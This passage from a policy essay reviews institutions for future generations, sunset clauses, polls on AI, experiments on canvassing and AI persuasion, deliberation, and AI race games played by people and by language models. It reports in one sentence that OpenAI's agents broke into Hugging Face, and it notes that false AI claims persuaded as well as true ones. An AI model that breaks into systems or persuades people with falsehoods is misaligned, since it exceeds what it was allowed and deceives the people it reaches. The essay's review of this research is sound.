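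Schmidt and Barrett say explicitly that these reasons don't show that an individual should work on institutions. The argument is about what governments should do, and an individual would still have to find a way to influence a government. Someone who donates to a campaign for constitutional reform may have as little chance of success as with any other long-term bet.

Schmidt and Barrett find it plausible that institutions can improve life over the next few thousand years, but claims about millions of years need extra assumptions. If the risk of human extinction stayed at 0.1 percent a year, for example, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. Work done now would then matter to the very distant future only if the risk later fell to almost nothing. For shorter periods, they suggest making institutions better at improving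 themselves through experiments and learning, because nobody can design the right ones for the year 3000. Stickiness can also do harm, and many former colonies are still struggling with institutions that their colonisers left behind.

### Bodies that represent future generations

Future people can't vote, so some countries have created public bodies to represent them. The three best-known bodies differ mainly in how far they can interfere with other people's decisions.

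| Body | Powers | Effect on decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales (since 2016) | Advises and reviews about 50 public bodies, which must follow its recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing; has no veto | Opposed a motorway that the government cancelled in 2019 | Still operating |
| Committee for the Future, Finland (since 1993) | Members of parliament answer the government's report on the future, study new technology and advise other committees | Mostly indirect, through debate and research | Permanent since 2000 |
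| Commission for Future Generations, Israel (2001–2006) | Examined bills, demanded information and could ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a vote | Gained bargaining power from the threat of delay | Parliament appointed no successor and later repealed the law |

In the most famous Welsh case, the commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that a planned motorway near Newport conflicted with the law on future generations, while a planning inspector recommended building it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost, well over £1 billion, and its environmental damage. Howe's objection may have strengthened his case, but he had enough other reasons that he might have rejected the road anyway. The law is also hard to enforce in court. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it against a school closure, largely because its duties were so general.

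Finland's committee probably survives because it doesn't threaten anyone. Its members come from the parliament's parties, it rarely handles legislation, and a seat on it gives politicians time to learn about subjects such as new technology. Israel's commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, was an outsider who could slow down the parliament's work. Legislators complained about the cost and the extent of his authority, and they let the post lapse when his term ended. Hungary's independent ombudsman for future generations, created in 2008, also had fairly strong powers, and a new government reduced the post to a deputy's job within four years.

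Four countries are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest a trade-off. Politicians have a reason to abolish a body that can obstruct them, but a body without that power may achieve little. The Welsh requirement to give public reasons is a sensible compromise because it embarrasses officials without stopping them, although it works best on those who mind being embarrassed.

Tyler John and MacAskill have proposed a wider set of reforms, which Cargill and John summarise: government research institutes and archivists, assessments of how laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and legislative chambers to represent future generations. A chamber with real power would face the Israeli problem on a larger scale. A group in the UK Parliament has taken a more modest approach. According to its own coordinator, it gathered 75 members with about one year of full-time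 staff work and helped persuade Parliament to set up a committee on risk. A bill it supported, modelled on the Welsh law, didn't pass.

### Laws that expire

Another way to protect future people is to bind them less by using sunset clauses, which make laws expire and which MacAskill favours. Forethought recommends them where nobody yet knows what the right decision is, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of a national or international project to build AGI. Its example is Intelsat's interim agreements.

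If AI compressed decades of change into a few years, a law set to expire after 20 years might outlast the conditions it was written for. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, instead of on a fixed date. This fits the problem better, but officials would have to measure computation across many companies and countries, some of which would have a reason to under-report it.

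American history shows what expiry dates can and can't do. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day allowed. But slavery itself had no expiry date and kept growing until the Civil War. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

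A sunset clause therefore favours whoever would rather not have the law. This is an advantage when the law lets one company or country control AGI, because the controller has to win support again. It could be a serious weakness in a safety rule, since developers would only need to block the renewal vote. Rights may be even harder to make temporary. If a government gave AI systems the right to vote for ten years, they would presumably help decide whether to keep it.

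### Decisions about AI in the next few years

The abolitionists began their campaign in 1787 and needed 20 years to end the British slave trade and 46 to win emancipation. By 1792, after five years, they had great public support and a favourable vote but no law. Trying to change values broadly is therefore a poor way to influence AI decisions that governments and companies may make before a campaign of the same speed could succeed.

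Brown's account suggests a quicker approach, which is to help people act on values they already hold. Many Britons disliked slavery long before they opposed it, and began to oppose it when doing so became useful to them. An AI researcher who privately thinks a release is reckless may need colleagues who agree, a manager who will listen, or some credit for objecting, rather than persuasion. Reformers can't cause a crisis, but they can prepare for one by drafting laws and finding allies. This takes little effort compared with changing a society's values, though much of the preparation will be wasted if no crisis comes.

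Compensation may be less useful now than it was in 1833. Slave owners accepted it partly because revolts had made their property less valuable, but AI developers expect their assets to become much more valuable. Slavery's defenders also talked of gradual improvement to gain time, and an AI company could similarly support mild rules to delay strict ones.

The comparison is weakest for efforts to expand the moral circle. Enslaved people ran away, fought, wrote books and made slavery more expensive, and if Leon-Ablan is right, this changed votes in Parliament. Farm animals can do almost none of that. AI systems might be able to, but people would probably treat an AI revolt as a reason for tighter control. Advocates for either group would have to rely much more on the conscience of those who benefit, and in Britain it took a lost war and a new industrial class to mobilise that conscience.

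Institutions can change faster than values when a government wants them to. The Welsh commissioner took office within a year of the law that created the post and had a part in a major decision three years later. A government could give an existing regulator or auditor a similar right to question its plans for using AI, and require ministers to answer in public. The same bill could set an expiry date for any emergency powers over AI, which would cost almost nothing and wouldn't depend on predicting the future correctly.

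## Surveys of what people want from AI

Reformers who want to help people act on values they already hold need to know what those values are. Surveys are the most direct evidence, although what people tell a pollster may differ from what they would vote or pay for. Most of the recent surveys are American.

### Concern and the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults about its pace, and 63 percent answered "too quickly", 19 percent "about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question, and 64 percent said too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is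 developing too fast*).

One poll was taken before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the other after. Their figures are similar, but they don't show whether opinion changed, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Without those people, Pew's figure would be 75 percent.

General unease has been stable for longer. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, with all of the rise occurring by 2023. Among people under 30, however, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026.

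The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Among respondents, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent that it would cause human extinction. Still, half said AI was good for them personally.

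### How the question changes the answer

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. When another Fox News poll asked simply about the pace of AI use, only 6 in 10 called it too quick, while 3 in 10 thought it about right (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). The first question used the word "carefully", which is easy to agree with, and offered no option for people who were content with the current pace.

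The same thing can happen within a single sample. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021. In 2023, 49 percent of respondents said AI development was too fast, but 71 percent supported regulation that would slow it down. Some of the difference probably comes from people's tendency to agree with statements, and AIMS excludes people with no opinion from its agreement figures.

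People can also agree that AI matters without caring about it more than other issues. In AIMS, 72 percent agreed that AI safety is among the most important issues in the world. But when Blue Rose Research (2026), a US polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people that January, AI ranked 29th out of 39 political issues, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo, reporting on the firm's polling, claimed that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is consistent with 29th place, since ten issues ranked below AI. A politician who ignores AI safety may lose few votes if most of the people who call it important vote based on other issues.

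### Trust in companies and governments

Americans want rules for AI, but most don't expect the government to make good ones. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About 6 in 10 lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Neither party benefits much from this distrust. In the September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Yet *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than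 Donald Trump in eight policy areas, 24 percent answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any area. It may therefore be easier to build a coalition on AI than on most subjects, at least until the parties take firmer sides.

### Seven countries compared

The best recent comparison across countries is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether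 government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leans to safety, but could be chance | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
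| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other features. But in roughly 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 8 in 10 in the Fox News poll.

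Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, so their weak preference for safety doesn't mean they want AI to be unregulated. Some may also have hesitated to say in a survey that they would rather trust companies than the government. The last column is discouraging for diplomacy, because the two countries whose agreement matters most are the only two where respondents showed no preference for international rules.

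Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation and industry self-regulation, does not match what Americans want. They also find that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favour safety less strongly than others. If those who make decisions about AI resemble this group, they may be less cautious than the public, though they would still favour safety.

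National rivalry matters to many Americans. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, while 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. This is about as close as polling has come to measuring enmity between the two countries, but the race models depend on how much the countries' leaders would mind losing.

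### The moral standing of AI systems

Most AIMS questions are about sentient AI, meaning AI that could have experiences such as pleasure or suffering. Anthis and colleagues report that in 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI systems deserve respect, while 38 percent supported legal rights for them. People agreed more readily when a statement described the AI as sentient. Much of their concern therefore depends on whether an AI is sentient, which nobody knows how to check.

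Many people oppose the creation of sentient AI. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute gave the same survey to 1,099 Americans from panels chosen to match the population and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit volunteers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that 66 percent of the first group supported a ban on developing sentient AI, against 57 percent of the second. This suggests that the choice of panel can affect results as much as the wording of a question. Prolific's users were more educated and more liberal, but such differences explained little of the gap in moral concern between the two groups.

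People could support a ban out of concern for the systems or fear of them, and the question doesn't distinguish between these motives. In the better-matched group, 17 percent thought sentient AI already existed and another 38 percent weren't sure. If they meant what they said about respect, over half the group had some reason to worry about how people treat today's systems.

These answers give advocates for a wider moral circle some support, though perhaps less than it seems. Baumann's observation that people who love their pets do nothing for farm animals applies here too, since 90 percent of the same group described themselves as meat-eaters. People can endorse respect for AI systems in a questionnaire without giving anything up, so it would be more informative to ask how much they would pay, or what services they would give up, to protect a system that might be sentient.

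### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers, carried out by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The median researcher gave a 5 percent probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. A separate group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the numbers vary too much with the wording of the question to use in a calculation.

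*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many machine-learning experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

Researchers and the public agree that AI needs rules but differ about how urgently it needs them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but the voters thought large-scale risks were more likely and more serious. The difference is wider for AI with subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups whether governments should regulate such systems now, on a scale from −2 to 2 with 0 as neutral. The average was 0.81 for the public and −0.09 for the researchers.

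In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who most trusted international and scientific organisations to be in charge of AI and had little trust in national militaries. Companies did not lead the field as clearly then as they do now.

Expert surveys also reach few of the people who make the decisions about AI. Of the 272 specialists who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine said they worked at a frontier AI company and 102 at a university.

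### Whether opinion reaches lawmakers

The best-known test of whose opinions influence policy in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of major interest groups. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

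On their own, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy reasonably well. Their apparent influence almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and for interest groups. Middle-income Americans had mostly been getting their way when they agreed with the affluent. The government adopted about 18 percent of the policy changes that a fifth of affluent people supported and about 45 percent of those that four fifths supported.

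The main difficulty is that rich and middle-income people usually agree, so few cases can be used to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) argues that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later looked only at the 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 53 percent and the middle on 47 percent, a gap too small to fit what most people mean by oligarchy.

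Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, argues that when ordinary people get what they want because richer people happen to want the same thing, that isn't the same as having influence. This seems right as a point about democracy, but it matters less to someone who only wants a particular law passed. The critics have shown that Gilens and Page's strongest conclusion is shaky, but they haven't shown that the public has much influence of its own.

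If Gilens and Page are roughly right, AI policy depends heavily on affluent people and business lobbies. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that affluent people also lean towards safety, so the public might get some of what it wants by coincidence, though companies could still stop rules they oppose.

No published study seems to have tested whether public opinion has changed an AI law. There is also little research on what officials think about AI. The 2025 paper on local officials identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials that dealt mainly with uses such as self-driving cars. In September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast while their president opposed slowing it down, which shows that a government can resist public opinion for a while, particularly on an issue that few voters rank first.

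### Whether opinion reaches developers

Public opinion could influence developers through their customers even without new laws, but customers have given them little reason to slow down. Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of American adults used AI chatbots in early 2026, compared with a third in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half over the same period. Many people evidently use a product whose development worries them, much as many Britons bought slave-grown sugar while disliking slavery.

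Surveys can't show whether developers would act differently if opinion changed. To find out, researchers would need cases where opinion shifted for reasons unrelated to the developers' conduct, and would have to compare what developers did there with what they did elsewhere. There are very few separate cases to compare, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and most of them sell the same systems in many countries.

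## Experiments on attitudes, deliberation and cooperation

Surveys record what people think of AI at one moment. Researchers run experiments with conversations, discussion groups and games to find out what would change people's minds or behaviour.

### Conversations on the doorstep

In deep canvassing, a campaigner talks to a stranger for about ten minutes, listens without judging, and asks about the stranger's experiences instead of just arguing. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports the best-known test, conducted in Miami after the county had banned discrimination against transgender people.

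Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 voters by post to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They assigned the 1,825 who responded to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling, and 56 canvassers reached 501 of them at home. Because canvassers visited both groups, the researchers could compare the people who opened the door in each. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers showed a video with arguments from both sides and asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. They then asked whether that experience helped the voters understand what transgender people go through.

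The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and the effect was still there three months later. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Support for the anti-discrimination law didn't differ between the groups at first, but it did once the survey defined "transgender", and the difference remained after respondents saw an attack advertisement. Several of the results on the law rest on a lenient statistical test, and fewer than 3 percent of the invited voters took part.

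An earlier study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported a similar effect for same-sex marriage, but the journal *Science* retracted it in 2015. Broockman and Kalla, who had helped expose its problems, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction left the idea unproven rather than disproved.

The pair's later experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports experiments with 6,869 voters on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants as well as transgender people. In the first experiment, the effect lasted at least four months but was only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. Conversations that contained only arguments had no effect, so the effect seems to have come from exchanging stories. Kalla and Broockman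 (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, compared kinds of story and found support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about someone else's experience.

The method doesn't work on every subject. The Assembly, a news outlet in North Carolina, reports that abortion was the only topic on which Broockman and Kalla found no effect. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), conversations increased support for reducing jail populations a week later, but the effect was limited after people heard a counter-message and after six months.

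AI can also do the canvassing. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 American adults talked with an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversations reduced anti-immigrant prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations, and 30 to 40 percent of that effect, or about 0.05 standard deviations, remained five weeks later. That is a very small change for one person, but it could matter if an AI talked to millions.

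### Concern for animals and artificial minds

Baumann worried that moral advocacy might improve people's values without improving their actions. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in an experiment published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to read about and discuss either charitable giving or the ethics of eating meat. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat-ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charitable-giving group.

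The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the first group and stayed at 52 percent in the second. The receipts are unusually good evidence that an argument can change behaviour, because they don't depend on what students said about themselves. But the students were already taking a philosophy class, the receipts covered only a short period, and most of those who came to think meat unethical may have kept buying it.

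Answers about the moral circle also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The psychologist Simon Laham found in 2009 that people who crossed out the beings that didn't deserve moral concern ended up with a larger circle than people who marked the beings that did.

The closest experiment on AI is probably one that Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis published in 2024. They showed 1,163 people descriptions of imaginary AI systems and asked how wrong it would be to harm them. A human-like body had one of the largest effects, along with traits such as expressing emotion and cooperating. A company could therefore raise or lower people's concern by changing how a system looks and talks, even if its capacity to suffer stayed the same. Advocates who rely on this sympathy might protect appealing systems and neglect others that need protection more.

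### When AI does the persuading

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

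| Persuader | Number | Preparation and pay | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics; £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
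| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Told to persuade with information | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims a persuader made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

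In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The experiment measured what people did with real money, though a decision about £1 matters less than most political or professional decisions.

Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to influence a decision made years later, but nobody knows whether the effects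 of many conversations would accumulate.

These results seem to conflict with the canvassing experiments, in which arguments alone had no effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The difference in topics may explain this. People with no firm view on a policy may be open to new information, whereas people prejudiced against a group may be moved more by hearing about one person's life. Moral advocacy for animals or AI systems could resemble either case.

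Any cause can use the same means of persuasion. Earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. True claims don't work much better than false ones, so AI persuasion probably favours whoever reaches the most people rather than whoever has the better case.

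Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could help small charities, but could also strengthen campaigns that can already afford to reach everyone. Even if all sides had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions their AI will argue for. In a debate about regulating AI, these companies would have a stake in the outcome and control the most effective means of persuasion. AI persuasion is therefore a poor foundation for work on society's values, and it matters who oversees it.

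### Deliberative polls

Deliberation is meant to help people reach their own conclusions. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. A control group that doesn't deliberate shows how far opinions would have shifted anyway.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI Act in October 2025. The act covered software that helps make decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people respectively. With 52 participants, the margin of error for Colorado is about 14 percentage points, so only a large change of opinion there would be distinguishable from chance.

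Colorado has since narrowed the law, but probably not because of the poll, since other pressures are enough to explain the change. According to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026), the governor set up a closed working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts that same October, and it agreed on a plan in March 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) adds that a federal executive order had criticised such laws and that a federal lawsuit challenged this one as unconstitutional.

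Deliberation can make people more supportive of AI. Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL) lists a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on the use of AI in public decisions such as parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about specific uses. Organising deliberation to slow AI down might therefore have the opposite effect.

Companies have taken part too. Meta's forum on AI changed some opinions substantially, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), and participants in every country gave it at least 8 out of 10. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum with six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, and 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if users had to approve the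 final step. Executives from Meta and Cohere praised the forum but did not name a product or policy they would change.

A few public consultations have been followed by changes. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models, and it later added one of their principles, on respect for disability rights, to the list it trained Claude on. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry had about 450 citizens discuss AI-generated scams and false information online, and within months the legislature passed a law that made platforms check who was paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, gives the deliberation much of the credit, but fraud was already a political problem in Taiwan and the law might have passed anyway.

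The clearest case is South Korea's 2017 decision on two nuclear reactors. The government paused their construction, which the new president had promised to stop, and agreed in advance to accept the verdict of 471 citizens. After a month of study and discussion, 59.5 percent of them wanted to finish the reactors, and the government did. None of the companies in the 2025 forum appears to have made such a commitment, and without one, leaders are mostly free to ignore the results of a deliberative poll.

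### An AI that writes the compromise

Deliberation is slow and needs skilled mediators. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Botvinick and Summerfield, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and the AI drafts statements it predicts the whole group would endorse. The members rate and criticise these statements, and the AI then revises them.

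The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer and less biased. Groups became less divided after using the AI, but groups that only shared their opinions did not. The preference for the AI's statements is modest, but an AI mediator could serve thousands of groups at once.

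Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval, which isn't the same as finding a good policy. People might approve of a vague statement because it avoids the point they disagree on. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. This seems especially important if the purpose is to build trust between groups, because people who have each bargained with a machine may not trust each other any more than before.

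Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined whether language models are good at such tasks. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a related experiment that assigned over 4,000 Americans either to discuss topics from earlier deliberative polls with one of six AI models or to chat about travel. The discussions shifted opinions modestly, generally in the same directions as the original polls had. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that nobody has told to persuade, but the experiment did not test a mediator whose owner wants a particular outcome.

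Governments have begun to use AI in consultations. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Engaged California, a state programme whose first subject was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. AI can sort thousands of comments into themes while keeping minority views visible. This task is less ambitious than mediation and easier for people to check.

### Volunteers in an AI race

The race models predict how rivals would behave if they had certain goals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers as rival companies and had them play such a race for money. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development.

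A safe move takes a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. An unsafe move also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, but players don't know when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them. However, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

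The table shows what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 |

At the two higher levels of risk, it is far better for both players to play safe than for both to be reckless. But a single unsafe move can overtake a rival who always plays safe, and in nine rounds it carries at most a 10 percent chance of a setback. Each player is therefore tempted to make one unsafe move, and the rival can catch up only by doing the same.

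Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe play either.

They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players copied their rivals. If a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

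The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also found this pattern after their main predictions had failed, which makes it more likely to be a fluke, as they acknowledge.

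The design leaves out two things that matter for AI. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster at an AI company could hurt everyone. People might be more careful if they could harm others, or less careful if others shared the loss.

Still, the copying fits models in which whether rivals race depends on trust. If people mostly respond to what they see a rival do, visible restraint could spread the same way as visible recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest repeating the game with monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown, which would be much more useful to a diplomat than another measurement of how often people take risks.

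### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race. People had chosen the unsafe option 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. Among the models, the figure ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

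Each model's play also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 percent, was almost the same as people's, but its mix of strategies was different.

These figures don't measure how safe a model is in general, and it isn't clear that the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Its share of unsafe moves also ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story around the game, although the payoffs stayed the same.

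In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent), which is consistent with players taking risks for fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model played unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). A researcher who used language models to simulate rival companies could therefore get almost any answer by choosing the model and the prompt. The results are more relevant to companies that let AI agents make competitive decisions, since the choice of model could affect how many risks those companies take.

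### Whether leaders behave like volunteers

Numbers measured in online volunteers, who have a few minutes and a small bonus at stake, are unlikely to apply to an executive deciding whether to release a model. The executive has advisers, investors and months of information, and may lose a company or endanger the public.

Political elites and the public may respond to experimental treatments more similarly than it seems, at least in the direction of the effect. Joshua Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 comparisons in which researchers gave both groups the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists tend to overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. But most of those experiments used hypothetical questions, so they can't show what leaders do when their own position is at risk.

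War games are closer to the real setting. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The experts' choices are more informative than those of online volunteers, although the experts also knew the crisis wasn't real.

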